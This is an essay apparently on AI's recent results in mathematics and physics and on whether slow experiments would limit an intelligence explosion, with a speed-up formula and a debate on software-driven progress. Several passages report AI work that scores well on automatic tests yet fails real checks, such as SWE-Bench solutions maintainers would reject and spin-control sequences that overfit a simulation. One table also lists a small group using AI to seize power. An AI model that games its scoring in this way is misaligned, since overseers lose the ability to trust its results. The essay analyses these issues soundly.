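*Formal proofs* are much harder to fake. They are written in a programming language such as Lean, so a computer can check that every step follows from the axioms. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a colleague found a serious gap that took more than a year to repair. The final proof is 129 pages long. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had used Claude to produce a version that a computer can check, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*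 (2026).

In mathematics, even an unsuccessful attempt can quickly produce a new result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, but raised the fraction of those zeros known to be in the predicted place.

Some of the new theorems concern models that physicists use. *Percolation* is a simple model of water seeping through rock, in which each link in an infinite grid is open with probability p. Above a critical value of p, the open links form an infinite connected network. Mathematicians had proved that no such network exists exactly at the critical value in two dimensions, but they could not prove it in three. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have now solved the problem, and they cite a Lean proof for every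 dimension from two upwards. But the proof applies to an idealised grid, and a geologist would still have to measure how well the grid represents a particular rock.

### What a theorem about fluids establishes

The same distinction applies to the most famous of these results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with velocity v, pressure p, density ρ and viscosity ν, they are

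∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = −∇p/ρ + ν∇²v and ∇·v = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side is the sum of the push from pressure differences and the friction that smooths the flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or a proof that it can break down.

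Conservation of energy does not prevent a fluid from concentrating its motion into smaller and faster swirls. If the equations allow a certain swirl, they also allow one half as wide and twice as fast. The smaller swirl has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it contains half the energy. The hard part is working out whether friction always stops this concentration.

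On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released the preprint *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes* with a formal proof. The preprint claims that a flow can start smooth and break down after a finite time despite friction. In a post on 4gravitons, von Hippel puts the cost at $15 million.

Chandra and colleagues consider the problem solved. The formal proof is a good reason to trust the reasoning, but people also have to confirm that it proves the statement the Clay Institute asked about. The institute's rules require publication, and then at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept the proof, before it can award the prize.

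OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors, so it would be premature to count all 722 as theorems.

Even if the Navier–Stokes proof is right, it doesn't mean that water can flow infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth and incompressible. Real water is made of molecules about 0.3 nanometres apart, and it compresses noticeably as its speed approaches that of sound, about 1,500 metres per second. A swirl that kept shrinking and speeding up would reach one of these limits, and the equations would stop describing it.

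The theorem is about the equations and would hold even if water did not exist. Engineers trust the equations for pipes and aircraft because the predictions match measurements, and the proof does not change that. Physicists can use a breakdown in a theory to decide where to look for a better one, but they already know that the better description of water involves molecules.

### Principles and taste

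Chandra and colleagues think that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and they try to explain why. A precise calculation comes late in a theorist's work, after someone has built a theory and decided what question to answer with it. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues have found that current agents are not good at this. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that people might find dull. They acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

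The three results fit this explanation, since Strominger, Schwartz and von Hippel picked the problems. Claude chose from von Hippel's list, but it was told to look for a problem it could solve, not the most important one.

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three categories: solutions and predictions, such as a weather forecast; equations and laws, such as Kepler's; and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity. They find examples of AI making the first two kinds of discovery but none of it making the third. They also think AI has been moving in the wrong direction. Early programs such as BACON looked for explicit laws, while recent successes such as GraphCast predict very accurately without giving a law. If this continues, they say, AI may become extraordinarily good at prediction but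 never propose a serious theory of quantum gravity.

They think AI can be creative, and their examples include an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But they think AI lacks the judgement to tell which new ideas are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, and revolutionary ideas look wrong to most of the field at first.

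Formal proof does not solve this problem, because Lean checks what follows from fixed axioms and cannot detect when the axioms need replacing. Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that would adopt provisional principles, work out their consequences, check these against data and known constraints, and revise any principles that fail. This seems a sensible way to use existing data.

The supposed trend away from explicit laws is the weakest part of Shalyt and colleagues' argument. GraphCast was built to forecast weather, so it shouldn't be expected to produce a physical principle. They accept that the trend reflects what people have chosen to build. Language models are also moving toward explicit results, such as the gluon formula and the nine-loop amplitude. Einstein's work supports their argument less clearly than they suggest. They say that he did not build general relativity from data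 about Mercury. He did not start from those data, but his Mercury calculation helped him reach the final equations.

No AI appears to have introduced a successful new principle yet. Current AI may be too limited, or the remaining theories may be too complicated or too hard to test for anyone to find. One proposed way to distinguish these explanations is to test AI in invented worlds and with historical cutoffs. If AI found simple theories in those tests but not in real physics, the bottleneck would more likely be the remaining theories than the AI.

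Some physicists expect AI to develop taste fairly soon. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in March, Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). His evidence was that the number of parameters in the models grows about tenfold each year. Parameter count is a poor measure of ability, because a model with ten times as many parameters is not ten times as good at physics, let alone at choosing problems.

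Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disagreed with Schwartz. He argued that asking good questions is the essence of physics, that only people have done it so far, and that language models can only give the consensus answer. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture makes that last claim hard to defend. But Ginsberg and Schwartz both said that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. If so, taste is only a temporary obstacle for AI.

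But taste also depends on feedback, which is slow in fundamental physics. Theorists had to wait for the LHC to learn that they had been too hopeful about superpartners. A model could improve its taste quickly in mathematics by finding out which questions lead to theorems, but a question that leads to good mathematics can still be the wrong one to ask about nature.

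## Models of research speed and the bearing on an intelligence explosion

Slow feedback is also the basis of an argument that an intelligence explosion could not go very fast. It runs as follows:

1. In a fast intelligence explosion, AI would fit decades of scientific and technological progress into a few years or less.
2. Most of that progress depends on new experiments.
3. Experiments take time, and better or faster thinking cannot shorten that time by much.
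4. Therefore science and technology cannot speed up by much, and a fast intelligence explosion will not happen.

Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* (2008) takes its title from his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He supposes that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and expects "not much" to happen the next day. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. People have to build enormous machines to learn about subatomic particles, and he thinks even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it imitates, but checking it against the real thing still takes calendar time.

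Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science. He argues against the idea that great discoveries would follow within hours or days, so he leaves open whether AI could fit a century of progress into a decade.

He also overstates his case. Physicists learned something new from BaBar's collisions eighteen years after the experiment stopped recording them. Protein folding is a stronger counterexample. He quotes a scenario in which a superintelligence solves it in a few hours, and treats this as an example of thinkism. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, about as accurately as laboratory measurements that can take months. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that experimenters had measured over roughly fifty years. A machine can apparently replace many experiments if the question closely resembles ones that experiments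 have already answered.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doubts that they would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that a shortage of data would make their intelligence nearly useless. He gives particle physics as an example of a field where the shortage would matter. Its theorists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he isn't sure that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

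Amodei expects such limits to matter most at first. Later, AI might find ways around many of them, for example by inventing tests on cells in a dish that replace animal experiments. In a footnote, he adds that AI will probably build even smarter AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit how much difference this makes.

Amodei's more recent essays make bolder claims about AI's abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 he thought powerful AI might arrive within one or two years and compared it to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) puts AI's recent gains in physics on a par with its gains in writing code. These claims are compatible with what he said about particle physics, since an AI can be brilliant at physics and still lack the data to choose between theories.

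### A formula for research speed

How much AI could speed up a research project depends on how much of the project's time goes on thinking. Call that share f, so that experiments take the remaining 1 − f. If AI makes the thinking k times faster, the thinking takes f/k of the original time. If better reasoning also lets researchers manage with m times fewer experiments, the experiments take (1 − f)/m. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

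speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/m + f/k).

With m = 1, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. The table gives the speed-up when AI thinks a thousand times faster than people.

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Same number of experiments (m = 1) | 5 times fewer (m = 5) | 100 times fewer (m = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
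| 10% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 110 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10 | 180 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 48 | 530 |

If half the time goes on thinking (f = 1/2) and the number of experiments stays the same (m = 1), thinking a thousand or even a million times faster only roughly doubles the overall speed. However fast the thinking, the speed-up can't exceed m/(1 − f).

The share f varies widely within physics. Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years, and the eclipse that confirmed his prediction about starlight came four years later. If we count all twelve years, f is two thirds, and a theorist a thousand times faster would have made the whole process about three times faster. The Higgs boson took 48 years to confirm. Even if we allow five years of thought before the prediction, f is about 9 per cent and the speed-up is a factor of 1.1.

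Amodei thinks that enough talented researchers could make biology's most important discoveries ten times more often. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than people could achieve that speed-up with the same number of experiments if f, the share of research time people spend thinking, is about 91 per cent. If f is 50 per cent, the AI would need to use about a fifth as many experiments.

He gives some reasons to think that f is high for these discoveries. One is that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. However, in 1987 they had noticed only some oddly repeated DNA, and they needed an experiment, published in 2007, to show that it protects bacteria from viruses. So they spent some of those 25 years without the evidence they needed.

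Fitting a decade of progress into a month would require a 120-fold speed-up. If f is 50 per cent and k is 1,000, researchers would have to do about 1/64 as many experiments, or do them about 64 times faster.

### What the formula leaves out

Researchers often think and experiment at the same time. Theorists, for example, kept working while CERN built the LHC. The formula assumes instead that one follows the other. If ten years of thinking and ten years of construction overlap completely, the project takes ten years, and instant thinking would save no time. In such cases the formula overestimates how much AI would speed up research.

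It can also be too pessimistic, because it allows for fewer experiments but not for quicker ones. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimental work: do each experiment faster, do it more efficiently, do many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. If each experiment becomes s times faster, the first term of the formula becomes (1 − f)/(ms), so making experiments quicker helps as much as reducing their number by the same factor. A commenter on Amodei's essay suggested that humanlike robots would make real-world experiments at least ten times faster. If half the time is spent on thinking, that would raise the overall speed-up from 2 to about 20. The suggestion seems plausible for a laboratory where people move samples around by hand, but robots cannot make bacteria divide faster or an eclipse happen sooner.

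*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when engineers developed radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within about six years. It estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, though it calls this figure subjective. This is good evidence that people can build and test things much faster when they try hard enough. But the Manhattan Project relied on far more experiments and enormous factories, so it provides little evidence about what better thinking can achieve without them.

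Doing experiments in parallel saves time but can increase their number. Suppose an effect appears at some point on a scale of 1,000 settings and persists at every higher setting, and each test takes a day. A physicist who tests the middle setting and then halves the range each time will find the threshold in ten tests over ten days. With a thousand sets of equipment, the physicist could test every setting at once and finish in a day, but would run a hundred times as many tests. This works for cheap experiments, but no country will build a thousand colliders. Amodei also points out that scientists often need one result before they know what to try next.

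The shares of time spent on thinking and experiments also change as AI improves. In the example where the two start out equal, thinking a thousand times faster cuts its share of the remaining time to about 0.1 per cent. It would then make sense to think much harder about each experiment. If an AI did a hundred times as much thinking as people do, and therefore needed only a fifth as many experiments, the thinking would take 5 per cent of the original project's time and the experiments 10 per cent. The overall speed-up would be 6.7, compared with 2 if the AI did only as much thinking as people do.

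Some research time goes to political decisions rather than to thinking or experiments. For example, CERN's member states have to decide whether to pay for a new collider, and AI could improve the designs without speeding up that decision.

The formula also doesn't allow for experiments that find nothing. David Gross, a physicist quoted in *Visions of Future Physics*, has argued for a new collider because "we need more hints from nature". The blogger Jester replied that if even a 100 TeV machine found no new particles, physicists would be as clueless as before. They would at least have ruled out some theories, but nobody can predict how many experiments it will take to find the right one. An AI that proposed many more theories might increase that number, because there would be more to rule out.

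### How many experiments better reasoning could save

The result depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured. *Think Twice* supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, which would make m 100. It supports this partly with a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 42 pixels. But they had already seen many portraits of Napoleon, so they only had to work out which familiar face the picture showed. Someone who had never seen his face could not have drawn it from those pixels.

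The history of physics provides some better examples. Decades of surveys within France had got the Earth's shape wrong, and Maupertuis corrected the error by measuring one meridian arc in Lapland. Lee and Yang identified experiments that could test whether weak interactions conserve parity, and within about seven months two groups had shown that they do not.

AI can already help design better instruments. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that a computer search had found. In simulation, many of them performed better than the best human designs for the next generation. The search started from a large set of lasers, mirrors and other parts and adjusted how they were connected. One strange-looking design sent light around an extra ring several kilometres long, which reduced quantum noise in a way that theorists had described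 decades earlier but nobody had tried in a detector.

Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if its designers had known about this. A detector that is 10 per cent more sensitive can detect the same kind of merger 10 per cent farther away, so it covers 33 per cent more space. One that is 15 per cent more sensitive covers 52 per cent more. LIGO would therefore have recorded a given number of mergers in about two thirds to three quarters of the time, which corresponds to an m of 1.3 to 1.5. Designs for later detectors are expected to bring larger gains, but only after the detectors are built.

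In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe six projects in which AI agents worked on problems from their laboratory. In one, an agent set up a spectrometer that measures how atomic nuclei respond to magnetic fields. It started with the instrument uncalibrated and ran 151 experiments on it in 20.8 hours, or about one every eight minutes. Software rejected any setting outside the limits the researchers had approved. The agent saved time by working quickly and without a break, so the result is stronger evidence that AI can speed up experiments than that it can reduce the number needed.

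Another agent designed a circuit board that delivers microwaves to a crystal. It ran 418 simulations in six days, and its final design produced a field 2.7 times stronger than the best design from its first round. The simulations may have replaced many prototypes, since the equations for microwaves in copper are well known. But the researchers twice had to correct the agent's physics, and they have not yet tested a finished board.

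The agents also got more out of existing measurements. One agent redesigned a neural network that estimates electric currents from magnetic images, and cut the average error on simulated images by about a third. If all of the error were random, matching that improvement with extra data would take about 2.2 times as many measurements. That would make m about 2 for one step of one task.

The most revealing project concerned a defect in boron nitride, a spot in the crystal where one boron atom is missing. The defect glows when a laser hits it, and how its brightness changes over time depends on how electrons move between its energy levels. The laboratory had already published a model with nine levels. An agent tried 101 kinds of model on five stored recordings, each made at a different laser power, and settled on one with eleven levels. The new model scored 0.83 on a measure of misfit, where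 lower is better, compared with 2.13 for the published model.

More levels give a model more freedom to fit noise, so the agent also tested whether a model fitted to four of the recordings could predict the fifth, withholding each in turn. The new model did much better on this test than the old one. But a different family of models, with fourteen levels, fitted almost as well, with scores of 1.00 to 1.10, and predicted the withheld recordings better on some measures. Reed and colleagues explain that new experiments could distinguish between the two, for example by using a stronger laser or leaving the defect in the dark for different lengths of time. Four days of computing improved the theory without new data and showed which new data would help.

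These projects show that AI can save experimental work, but they are weak evidence about how much. The researchers chose the projects from their own laboratory and did not compare the agents with people doing the same tasks, and all six projects were useful. Most of the projects also had an easy way to test the next idea, which fundamental physics often lacks.

There are also questions for which m has no useful value. If the answer is already in stored data, researchers need no new experiments, and only the speed of thought matters. If the answer requires one particular experiment that nobody has done, they need at least that one. A theorist who needs a new collider is in the second situation. Better reasoning could help to avoid building the wrong collider, but it could not halve the number needed.

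### Experiments that run on computers

Even if fundamental physics has to wait for experiments, AI research might not. Its experiments consist mainly of training and testing AI systems in data centres. A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven by better algorithms on roughly fixed hardware, so it requires no new particle accelerators or laws of physics. This is the main weakness in the argument from physics, which shows that some sciences would advance slowly but not that AI would.

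AI research still has bottlenecks of its own, possibly including a shortage of training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such a shortage would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

Today's AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. Forethought expects automated researchers to fix this by inventing better learning algorithms. The algorithm that trains a neural network to play chess can also train one to play Go, even though the chess network itself is useless at Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound. A learning algorithm developed inside a data centre might therefore work well outside it.

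The shortage would cause delays in two ways:

- Developers now improve their data partly by paying human experts to demonstrate tasks. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes more computing.
- AI understands today's methods well because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, there are no textbooks on it, so later systems will at first understand it less well. Forethought calls this cost a "paradigm tax".

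Forethought argues that these handicaps would be about equally large at every stage, so they would not change whether each step is faster than the one before. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in six months, and every further doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last. The sum of all the doublings, however many there are, is about 29 months. If the handicap makes each one take half as long again, the total rises to 44 months, but progress still accelerates. (In practice each doubling would still take some minimum time.)

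The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by more than 26 per cent with each doubling, because good examples became harder to make, progress would slow down instead. Forethought's best evidence that this won't happen is that developers already use automatic checks to train AI beyond human level at some tasks. Most of those tasks have answers that are easy to check, unlike choosing a promising research direction.

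Forethought takes the supply of computing power more seriously. The usual models of a software intelligence explosion depend on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, so that effort grows with the software, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, that is 79 per cent as long, the figure used above. But some algorithms show their advantages only in larger training runs, so progress might be half as fast if computing power stopped growing. Halving r to 0.75 would make each doubling take 26 per cent longer than the last. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion, and it is a stronger objection to one than any from particle physics.

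### Skills that need practice in the world

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that a software intelligence explosion would produce AI that is excellent at AI research and much less good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre can only aim for good scores on the tests available there. Reed thinks its scores would keep rising but its ability to run a company or design a useful weapon would not.

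He says programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning those jobs from text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. More efficient learning doesn't solve this if the relevant data don't exist, and neither does simulation when success depends on what customers, voters or opponents want, because the simulation's programmer would already have to know that.

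Even coding tests can mislead. Reed mentions that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known test of software repair. Reed and colleagues describe the same problem in a physics project, where agents searched for pulse sequences that keep a group of quantum spins undisturbed for longer. In the simulation used for scoring, the best sequence had an error almost a thousand times smaller than a published one. But it did worse than the published sequence when the researchers added moderate random differences between the spins, as a real material would have. Another candidate, with an error only about 30 times smaller, beat the published sequence in all 23 extra conditions the researchers had prepared.

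This example counts partly against Tom Reed as well. The researchers caught the problem with further simulations, without testing a real crystal, so a careful AI in a data centre could catch many such problems too, but not those caused by something nobody had thought to simulate.

He also doubts that automated researchers could develop a good general learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought's examples of chess, Go, text and images make this doubt less convincing. A data centre can hold many kinds of problems from science, games, software and historical records, and researchers can set some aside to test whether an algorithm works in a field that wasn't used to develop it.

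Reed doesn't deny that AI could automate AI research, and Forethought accepts that AI would then need data from many occupations before it could do most of the work in the economy. They disagree mainly about how long it would take to get that data. Forethought thinks a sufficiently good learner could get it in a few months, because it would need no more examples than a person does. Reed expects a long and expensive process of putting AI to work in the world.

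How much AI would gain from learning with fewer examples probably differs between fields. Millions of people write contracts or repair machines every day, so a system that needed only a few hundred examples could soon collect them. In fundamental physics, the relevant events may never have happened where a detector could record them. For example, if no proton has decayed in the Super-Kamiokande detector, no learning algorithm can find a decay in its records, however efficient the algorithm is.

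### Which outcomes need new laws of physics

Hardly any of the most important hopes and fears about AI depend on new fundamental laws, so the argument from physics matters less than it would if they did. The table sorts some examples by whether they need new laws and whether they need experiments outside a computer.

| Outcome | New fundamental laws? | Experiments in the physical world? |
|---|---|---|
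| Much better AI software | No | Few, but a lot of computing |
| Automated attacks on computer systems | No | Few, because attackers can practise on copies of the software |
| A small group using AI to seize power | No | None in physics, though people's reactions are hard to predict |
| Cures for cancer | No | Yes, on cells, animals and people |
| Engineered diseases | No | Probably yes |
| Cheap fusion power | No | Yes, on full-sized reactors |
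| Far more efficient computer chips | No | Yes, in factories |
| An explanation of dark matter | Probably | Yes |
| Travel faster than light | Yes, if it is possible at all | Yes |

Several of the dangers of an intelligence explosion require little or no physical experiment. One is extreme concentration of power, which Forethought wants institutions to prepare for before the explosion begins. A group with exclusive control of very capable AI might gain a great deal of power through software, money and persuasion before the next collider is built.

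Chips could also become much more efficient under known physical laws. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A commenter on Amodei's essay estimated that the A100, an AI chip from 2020, uses roughly ten million times the minimum for its calculations. Engineers may never get close to that limit, but they are still far from needing new laws to make better chips.

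New laws of physics have transformed technology before and might do so again. The transistor, invented in 1947, depends on the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. But quantum mechanics governs the ordinary matter that engineers already work with, while the laws that physicists are missing seem to matter mainly at enormous energies, over cosmic distances or for particles that barely interact with anything. It is hard to build a device that uses Higgs bosons, for example, because making one takes a giant collider and it decays in about 10⁻²² seconds.

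A few fears depend on unknown physics. One is that a high-energy experiment could trigger a catastrophic change in the vacuum. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, in collisions more energetic than the LHC's, which is good evidence that machines of that size are safe. To go far beyond those energies, a superintelligence would need an enormous machine, and people would probably notice it being built.

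However, physicists can know the relevant laws and still miss an important phenomenon. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons produces barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used an existing model, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, to explain that the uranium nucleus had split. The first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. Fission involved no new fundamental law, and the measured masses of nuclei already implied that splitting uranium would release an enormous amount of energy. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that nuclei might break into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously.

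An AI with the physics literature of 1936 could quite plausibly have predicted fission before anyone observed it. It could not have made a bomb by thinking alone, because engineers still had to measure how many neutrons each fission releases and build factories to separate uranium or produce plutonium. Better theory could let people learn sooner that a technology like this is possible, and how long they then have before someone builds it would depend on the experiments and construction required.
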